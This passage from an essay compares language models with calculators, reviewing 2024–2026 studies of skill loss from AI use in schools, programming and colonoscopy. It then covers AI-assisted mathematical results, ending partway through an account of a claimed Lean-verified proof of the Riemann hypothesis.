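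Different calculators can also give different answers to the same input. Some treat 1 ÷ 2√2 as 1 ÷ (2√2) and show 0.354, while others treat it as (1 ÷ 2) × √2 and show 0.707. But each calculator applies the same rule every time, and a user can find out which rule in a minute by entering a calculation with a known answer.

Voinea and colleagues object more convincingly that a calculator gives the right answer whenever the user sets up the sum correctly, while a language model can give a false answer even to a good question. Users therefore need to check its answers more, but its polished prose makes checking seem less necessary.

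How much a language model's mistakes matter depends on how easily people can check its answers. Jackson borrows from computer science the idea that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 will do. Some of a model's answers are also easy to check, since programmers can run tests on code and readers can follow up a citation. But Jackson argues that many people will not bother to check, especially near a deadline, and that nobody can look up what an answer has left out. The second problem does not arise with sums. Some of Jackson's students insisted that the software framework for the course lacked certain features, although a web search would have found them immediately.

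*The Calculator Moment* replies that a tool has to be right nearly all the time, not perfect, and that it has to be obvious when it is not working. Its author tested ChatGPT-5 in August 2025 and thought that language models had met that standard or come very close. They are much more accurate now than when critics first objected to the phrase. Jackson's claim at the end of 2025 that they were poor at exact reasoning is out of date, because they now produce long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Such checking makes a model's errors as easy to define as a calculator's, but it works only where somebody can state formally what a correct answer would be, which is possible for a theorem and much harder for a legal brief.

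The astronomer's other condition, that failure should be obvious, is harder for a language model to meet, because a wrong paragraph reads much like a right one. Improving the model may make the remaining errors even harder to catch. Jackson compares this with cars that drive themselves part of the time. Experts worry that their drivers grow bored and feel safe, then have to take over without knowing what is going on. A 2024 study by an American insurers' institute found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The students who trusted LaCour's rigged calculator behaved rather like those drivers.

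### Understanding the problem first

Even a calculator does not always require its user to understand the problem. Guest gives the example of a child who can read numerals and the plus sign but has never learned to add. The child can still get the right answer from a calculator, but not from an abacus, which requires knowing how to move the beads. Calculator users need to understand a problem stated in words, such as the restaurant bill or the vinegar, but not one already written as a sum.

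Guest classifies the relationship between a person and a machine rather than the machine itself. The relationship can enhance a person's abilities, replace some of their effort with neutral results, or displace a skill and do harm. Guest counts the calculator as neutral or helpful for adults who have mastered arithmetic, but harmful for a child who has not learned to add.

In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, similarly argues that a calculator does no damage to pupils who already understand place value and the basic operations, but "becomes harmful when it arrives before understanding". The essay gives no evidence for this. Among the school trials, Hembree's poor Grade 4 results fit the claim, but the success of England's CAN project, which gave calculators to six-year-olds, does not. What teachers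 do seems to matter at least as much as when pupils get calculators.

Moradifam thinks AI is more dangerous than the calculator because it supplies explanations as well as answers, so students can hand over their reasoning along with their arithmetic. Teachers may not realise how much students have handed over, because the work looks polished, and the students may not realise it either. People tend to believe they understand complicated things much better than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". Voinea and colleagues suggest that language models could strengthen this illusion, because users may mistake being able to get an explanation for being able to give one. A student who sees "2.41" on a calculator knows that they still have to explain it, but one who has just read three clear paragraphs about weak acids may feel that they have already done so.

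Students with money have long been able to cheat in this way by hiring tutors or buying books of solutions, and Moradifam points out that AI makes such help cheaper and more equally available. AI can also teach, which a pocket calculator cannot. A student can ask it for a hint, a simpler example or a different explanation, even on graduate-level topics, where tutors are very rare.

How students use a language model may depend on what teachers ask for. Voinea and colleagues compare two versions of a 1,500-word essay assignment. In one, the teacher gives no guidance about AI and grades structure and fluency, so a lightly edited machine essay can score well. In the other, students may use a model only to explore ideas. They log how it influenced their choice of angle, check at least one claim against a source, and discuss the essay with the teacher afterwards.

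Moradifam recommends asking students to compare methods or find the flaw in an argument, but admits that AI systems are getting better at these tasks, so such assignments may not work for long. Oral examinations would be harder to fake, but they take a lot of staff time. *The Calculator Moment* proposes that schools treat AI as they eventually treated calculators, by teaching the basics first, introducing the tool gradually and banning it from some exams. It predicts that coursework will suffer most. This plan can protect learning in the classroom, but it offers no such safeguard to an employer who never sees the exams.

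### A range of tasks that keeps growing

Jackson rejects the comparison mainly because calculators replaced only narrow skills. People who could not multiply large numbers managed perfectly well, particularly in England, where Jackson grew up and being bad with numbers was often "a badge of honor". Calculators also left some useful number skills to people. Jackson's example is estimating how much something grows if it doubles thirty times. Each doubling adds about 0.3 to the base-10 logarithm, so thirty add about 9, and the result is roughly 10⁹, or a billion.

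Jackson says that estimation was always separate from calculation and that calculators never took it over. This is true of the machines, but it somewhat understates the effect on people, who lost the daily practice in estimating that the slide rule had given them.

Language models automate a much broader range of skills than calculators do. Jackson says that worrying about people who cannot multiply 23 by 17 "seems quaint" beside the prospect of people who cannot write in full sentences. If writing is a form of thinking, as some people hold, losing it would damage much more than one school subject. Jackson also allows that people with dyslexia, for example, may have good ideas and struggle only to write them down, and that the critics of calculators may have been right all along about the loss of basic skills.

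The wide range of uses for language models is harder to plan for because it keeps changing. A pocket calculator's functions are fixed, and later models added graphs and algebra slowly enough for schools to keep up. Anthony Bucci objected in December 2023 that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, while chatbots have an open-ended one. *The Calculator Moment* calls a similar complaint by Rodriguez Louro unfair because it condemns the tool for being too useful. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks breadth makes a tool bad, but it does not help a teacher or trainee decide today which skills will be safe to drop in five years.

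The phrase has aged in this way. Willison coined it to stop people using ChatGPT as a search engine, although he noted that a few systems could already look things up. By August 2025 the astronomer, who had once agreed with him, wrote that AI was "incomparably better" than Google for complex queries. Mathematicians have seen a similar change. Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, recalls in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that everyone laughed at ChatGPT's attempts at mathematics when it came out in November 2022. In March 2026 he told colleagues that AI would soon prove theorems better than they could.

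OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a long series of steps on a computer without waiting for instructions. In October 2026 the agents completed, unaided, about 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

The 46 per cent is a share of the tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand to agents, not of all OpenAI's research. It understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents. Even so, no calculator doubled its success rate on an existing kind of task in seven months. A calculator's success rate was practically 100 per cent from the start on the tasks it could do, and zero on all others.

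### Work that the machine cannot do

That sharp boundary made it easy to see what work people should move to next. A school in 1975 could look at a chemistry exam and tell which parts a calculator would do. OpenAI had to measure what its agents could do, and found that they succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are still central to developing AI. The figures support that for now, but they give a young programmer little help in choosing a speciality, since nobody knows how long the success rate on coding tasks will stay at 25 per cent.

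People may keep doing some work for a while because AI agents are expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, far more than a person costs. But the first pocket calculators were expensive too, and the price of calculation kept falling.

Moradifam expects people to move towards framing problems, choosing which ones matter and judging whether an explanation is right. The calculator left these parts of the vinegar question to the student, but the model now does them too, at least for a question like that one. Moradifam argues more convincingly that what counts as interesting or deep in mathematics is for mathematicians to judge, because it depends partly on what they want. It is less clear how many people will be paid to make such judgements.

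*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) makes the best case for continuity. It describes AI as the latest in a long series of changes that mathematicians have absorbed, though some mathematicians took the earlier ones very badly. In the late nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind and others began to replace explicit calculation with abstract definitions. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared a colleague's abstract style to a pig loose in a beautiful garden, and feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. Mathematics survived, and the abstract style is now standard.

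Avigad concludes that AI is "nothing more than technology", and that mathematicians no more compete with it than drivers compete with their cars. The useful question is what they want to do with it, and Avigad wants them to direct a much wider set of tools than language models, including programs that search for patterns in mathematical data or for objects with particular properties. Technology companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems, and Avigad thinks a small fraction of mathematicians' effort could accomplish a lot elsewhere. Language models are also a clumsy way to do some kinds of mathematics. Avigad gives the example of one multiplying large numbers by describing every carried digit in words.

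The comparison with driving assumes that the driver chooses where to go. A calculator's user has to make the equivalent choice, but a language model's user can leave it to the model. Avigad worries that engineers and scientists will do this, asking an AI system instead of using mathematics to understand their work, and that mathematics will then lose much of its purpose and funding. In March Avigad rejected the consolation that people still play chess professionally although computers play it better, because schools do not make every child study chess and few people can earn a living by teaching it. The continuity Avigad describes would therefore depend on mathematicians learning to build and steer these tools.

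Avigad writes that some young mathematicians have learned to work with AI, but most of them had to leave universities for technology companies and start-ups because mathematics departments give no credit for publications in computer science. Their new work is interesting and pays well, but many of them miss mathematics.

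## Do people lose skills when AI helps them? Experiments and trials, 2024 to 2026

A language model can choose a method as well as carry it out, so it could leave people with less practice than a calculator did. Since 2024 researchers have tested whether using AI weakens people's skills. They usually let some people use AI for a task while others work without it, and then test everyone. As in the calculator trials, only a test without the tool can reveal skill loss. Results range from large losses to solid gains.

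### Good practice scores, poor exam scores

The best-known experiment took place in maths classes at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared students who practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, students who practised with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and students who practised without AI. Nearly a thousand students took part, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They later took an exam on the same material without AI.

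KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse in the exam. Students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than students without AI. They avoided the drop in exam scores, but their lead in practice did not carry over to the exam. Practice results alone would have made both chatbots look very effective.

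Other short experiments have had similar results, with exceptions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of this research, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's results at first but left them doing worse without it. The effect size was about −0.42, meaning that the average person who had used AI did worse than roughly 66 per cent of those who had not. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

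The survey also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more.

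*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested a rule that schools might reasonably adopt, making students work alone before they can use a chatbot. The experiment involved 334 university students preparing for an exam with money or another reward at stake. Some had only a textbook, some had to read by themselves before using an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the students with unrestricted access did best. Unlike the Turkish students, they had an immediate reason to learn the material rather than just finish the exercises.

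### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something new for their work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several jobs at once. Half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request, and half had no AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program keep running. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

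The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17 per cent. The effect size was 0.74, so the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 per cent of the AI users. With only 52 people this is a rough estimate, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not reliably faster, though all of its members finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had little to gain from this result.

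The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| What the programmer did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
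| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own patterns, so the table is not proof that asking for explanations protects learning. But it fits the results for Contractor and Reyes' students. Programmers who handed over all the work finished only a few minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and scored about 26 percentage points lower on the quiz.

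These programmers learned Trio less well than they could have but did not forget anything they already knew, so this is a case of never-skilling. More than half of them had been programming for at least seven years, yet the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

In the researchers' first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the next pilot, despite stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

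### AI tutors in ordinary lessons

Hour-long experiments are weak evidence about the effects of AI over a school year. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 lasted longer and tested AI as a teaching aid. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers eight weeks of lessons in Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in Tennessee for two school years. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that lasted three terms.

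| Trial | Who took part | Comparison group | Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Usual maths lessons | Separate maths test from an outside company | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | District's regular maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Classes that started a term later | Mostly supervised exams on paper, without AI | +0.32 |

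The results vary partly because the comparison groups had very different alternatives. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and pupils there went from ordinary lessons to tablets, work in pairs and a chatbot with knowledge of the subject. The trial's report equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so large because a typical year of schooling in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. In Tennessee, many pupils in the comparison group were already practising on software that adapted to their level, so the AI tutor had less to add.

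Pupils also used the tutors very differently. In Sierra Leone the teacher set the goals, pairs of pupils worked through them with Google's model Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 69 per cent of the pupils in these classes reached the planned 12 hours. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1 per cent of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4 per cent.

The Tennessee pupils practised on Khan Academy for 25 to 40 minutes a day. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, also withheld answers, but pupils had to click on it to get help for most of the trial, and they seldom did. Although 96 per cent tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without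 AI, so the extra practice probably explains most of the result. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tool as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

Pupils in other American schools have also used AI tutoring much less than planned. LA School Report describes a study of an AI tutoring program that pupils were supposed to use for two half-hour sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another.

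Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the differences. They encouraged university teachers to design their own AI tools, with technical help, and the teachers built practice tutors, simulated clients and coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers. Exam results improved more in these classes than in classes still waiting to start. The researchers contrast this gain with the losses in trials of generic or centrally designed tools. Two of the team, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also run the Turkish trial, which found such a loss.

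Their explanation does not fit every case. Google chose both the tool and the lesson structure in Sierra Leone, and pupils still gained. Li's teachers may also have written the exams, as university teachers usually do. If so, their AI practice questions would have resembled the exam questions, giving their students an advantage. Nearly half of the students who commented on what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation. The researchers say they could not tell which of the teachers' many designs worked.

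A good deal of evidence suggests that AI can teach well when a student works with it directly. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In a trial with pupils preparing for GCSE science, the English exams taken at about 16, those who revised with an AI platform averaged 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.33. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33 per cent) than in the AI group (28 per cent), which could have biased the result in either direction.

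Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried to address the problem of unused tutors by building AI help into mastery practice, in which a pupil has to get several answers right in a row before moving on. The combination produced their most encouraging scores on a delayed test, although the gains were only marginally significant. Mastery practice alone did not improve the delayed scores.

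### Experienced doctors when the AI is off

The students and programmers in these experiments were still learning, whereas doctors who have done a procedure for decades already have the skill and can only get worse at it through lack of practice. The main evidence on such doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies, which is not a language model, recognises suspicious shapes in the video and marks them on the screen.

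Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

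Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

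| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss or lasting gain after they stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that lasts only while doctors keep using AI looks more like a lapse of attention than forgetting. The Polish researchers also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance.

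The Polish drop may have other causes, since nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

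The Norwegian evidence also has gaps. Its range of uncertainty includes a fall in the experienced doctors' true rate from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. By then they also had about 17 months more practice on average than in the first phase, which could have hidden a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

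### Do people still notice the machine's errors?

The ability to check work matters more than most other skills here, because somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes. Anthropic gives this as a reason for studying programmers, since people will still need to find errors in code and guide the AI as it writes more of it. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the largest gap between the groups was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

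The quiz results are relevant to Cordasco's view that people can learn to judge work without producing it. The programmers who delegated everything did badly on a quiz that tested only whether they could understand and judge code. But the two who had the AI write code and then questioned it about that code got the best scores, 86 per cent. If a larger experiment confirmed their result, it would support Cordasco's view, provided that learners study what the AI produces.

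In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the AI switched on, compared with 28.4 per cent before it arrived. If they had kept looking as carefully as before and also followed the AI's markings, the rate should have gone up. They may have stopped catching what the AI missed. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the heavier workload could also explain it. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of breast X-rays in which doctors spotted fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

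Programmers who had used AI found the tasks easier but reported learning less than the others did, so they had some sense of what they were missing. This is mildly reassuring about the illusion of understanding that worries Voinea and colleagues, at least among adults who know their trade.

These studies don't directly measure how often people object to a wrong answer from a language model. LaCour and colleagues measured this for calculators by planting false answers, but neither Shen and Tamkin nor the colonoscopy researchers planted errors in the AI's output. A useful experiment would train some people with AI and others without it, then show both groups the same flawed answers.

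### How the results compare with the calculator's

In both the calculator trials and the AI trials, tools did the most harm when they replaced the practice through which people learn. Hembree found a sign of harm only in Grade 4, when children were still learning to multiply and divide on paper. The Turkish students and Shen and Tamkin's programmers were also still learning their material, and many of them let the AI do the exercise. The doctors in Norway had far more practice, and the AI only highlighted things on the screen while they kept steering and looking.

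Teaching made a difference with both calculators and AI. In England's CAN project, young children had calculators from the start and did well because their teachers built lessons around mental methods. Teachers in Sierra Leone built their lessons around discussion, and those in Li's study wrote their own tools. Pupils in Tennessee had a carefully designed tutor but mostly decided for themselves when to use it.

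Weaker pupils may fare differently with AI than with calculators. Ellington found that calculators improved the paper skills of low-ability pupils, whereas in Sierra Leone the pupils who were already good at maths gained the most from Gemini. Unlike a calculator, which gives every pupil the same answer to the same sum, a conversational tutor helps those who can read well and ask good questions. The Google researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading skills held some pupils back.

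The AI effects are also larger in both directions. On tests without the tool, average effects for calculators ran from −0.15 in Grade 4 to +0.14 in Hembree's other results, while the AI studies run from −0.74 among Shen and Tamkin's programmers to about +0.3 in the most successful teaching trials. Part of this gap comes from how researchers measured the effects. Hembree's figures are averages over many trials, which vary less than single trials. A quiz on what people did in the previous half hour also tends to give bigger effects than a broad test like Tennessee's. Even so, one would expect a wider range from a tool that can either do an entire exercise or explain it.

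Long-term effects remain unknown. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the Sierra Leone trial lasted about two months. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer courses, but this doesn't show what happens over periods nobody has studied. In *Get the unbalance right*, a study of cognitive offloading in route planning, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) describe worries about the lasting loss of unpractised abilities as "mainly speculative". They also review evidence that people who have been free to offload a task tend to keep offloading it, which could make small early losses grow.

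AI tools are changing faster than trials can test them. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the programmers typed questions to GPT-4o. Some programmers spent several minutes writing a single question, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. AI agents that carry out a whole task from a short instruction remove that step, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to cause larger skill losses.

In almost all these trials, the course still required the skill, the teacher taught it and an exam tested it. The calculator trials had the same design, so they could not detect a loss like the Dutch one in written division.

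## When the machine supplies the proof: mathematics from 1976 to 2026

The trials of AI tutors and coding assistants tested people on material that somebody already understood, but research mathematicians work on unanswered questions. In 2026 AI systems answered several famous ones. In Wilf's telescope analogy, the computer showed a pattern and a person still had to explain it with a proof. Mathematicians have been arguing about proofs that depend on a machine since 1976, when two of them used a computer to settle a problem about colouring maps.

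### A proof with too many cases to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

Most of Kempe's method survived. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If this map had a country with three neighbours or fewer, we could shrink that country away, colour the rest with four colours and then put it back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which would leave one free for it. So the map has no such country. Kempe ruled out countries with four neighbours by a longer argument, which was also correct. Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, so only the case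 of five remained, and his argument for that case was wrong.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois filled the gap in 1976 by studying clusters of countries instead of single ones. They listed nearly 1,500 clusters and showed by hand, in hundreds of pages, that any smallest bad map would have to contain one of them. A computer then showed that no smallest bad map could contain any of them. For each cluster, the program worked through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has nearly 200,000 essentially different colourings. The whole job took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

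Anyone could rerun the program used to prove the four-colour theorem, but nobody could read through all the cases. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, describes how the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko treated this as a challenge to accepted ideas about proof. Mathematicians had assumed that a person could survey a proof, or follow it from beginning to end. Anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

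Other philosophers were less troubled. Paul Teller replied that surveyability affects whether people can check a proof, not whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and therefore on whoever or whatever did the calculating. Kempe's proof supports these replies, because anybody could survey it, yet its error went unnoticed for eleven years.

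The geometer William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few people had doubted the four-color theorem after its computer-assisted proof. He thought they were unhappy with the proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes his view that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

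Thurston had produced results faster than other mathematicians came to understand them. In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. He solved so many problems that other mathematicians left the subject and warned students to stay out of it, although many interesting questions remained. He later concluded that he had published theorems without passing on the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought.

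### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. To use one to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first has to define "even". A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The user then takes two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and claims that their sum equals (k + m) + (k + m). The assistant accepts this only if the user cites the rules for reordering an addition. Those rules have proofs, which rest on other proofs, and so on down to a few axioms.

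Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains that in Lean, the most widely discussed of these systems, a small program called the kernel makes the final check. A reader needs to trust the kernel, but not the program or person that produced the proof. Volunteers maintain Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which covers much of an undergraduate mathematics course and a good deal of graduate work.

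In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole four-colour proof with a proof assistant called Coq. In 2014 Thomas Hales and his collaborators formally verified his proof of the sphere-stacking theorem, which referees had never been able to confirm completely. These projects largely answered Tymoczko's objection, since independent programs can check the same steps and only a small part of the software has to be trusted. They did little to address Thurston's concern, because a formal proof spells out every trivial step at the same length as the important ones.

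### Answers that are quick to check

Some of the AI results of 2026 fit Wilf's analogy well. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, rules that move points using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

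In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map's determinant is constant, but the map sends different points to the same place, so no rule can undo it. Anyone can check this by calculating one determinant and putting the points into the formulas. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) describes the equation as the length of a tweet. The same map works in higher dimensions if it leaves the extra coordinates unchanged. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

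Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, write that the hard part was finding the example among a huge number of possibilities. Like the factors of 8,633, it was easy to check once found. The formula shows that the conjecture is false but not why, so Wilf's condition held. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the explanation afterwards.

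In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, produced a similar result for Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest size for which nobody knew whether one existed had been 668 since 2005. The group found one of that size and one of each of the other eleven unresolved sizes below 2,000. A laptop can check the 668 grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

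Computer searches for unusual elliptic curves are older than these AI systems and most closely resemble astronomy. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and lines through known solutions keep producing more. All the solutions of this equation come from the first, so mathematicians say its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions.

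In 2006 Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Such examples do not settle whether ranks can grow without limit.

### A disproof from another field

In May an AI system had already produced a result that the telescope analogy does not cover. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. A spacing of 1/√65 gives more pairs, because two points are then one unit apart whenever the number of steps across squared plus the number of steps up squared is 65. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point has 16 others at that distance, or about eight pairs per point.

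Finer grids give more pairs per point, but the number rises extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for large n the number of pairs stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with an arrangement built from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation. According to Liu, many mathematicians think it deserves a place in a top journal.

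Schneier and Rafi explain that nobody had found the counterexample earlier because most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. An expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for one would probably have succeeded, but such experts had no particular reason to look. In this case the machine supplied the argument as well as the answer. The mathematicians still had to say which parts of the argument mattered, but they could read it, which nobody could do with Appel and Haken's cases.

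### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis has been the most famous open problem in mathematics for most of the time since 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to a trillion is too high by 38,263. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error there cannot exceed about 1.1 million. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, whose count has 98 digits, the hypothesis would guarantee that roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate are right.

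On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a claimed proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a generalised hypothesis about a wider family of functions. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months.

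Other people had checked it by the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests:

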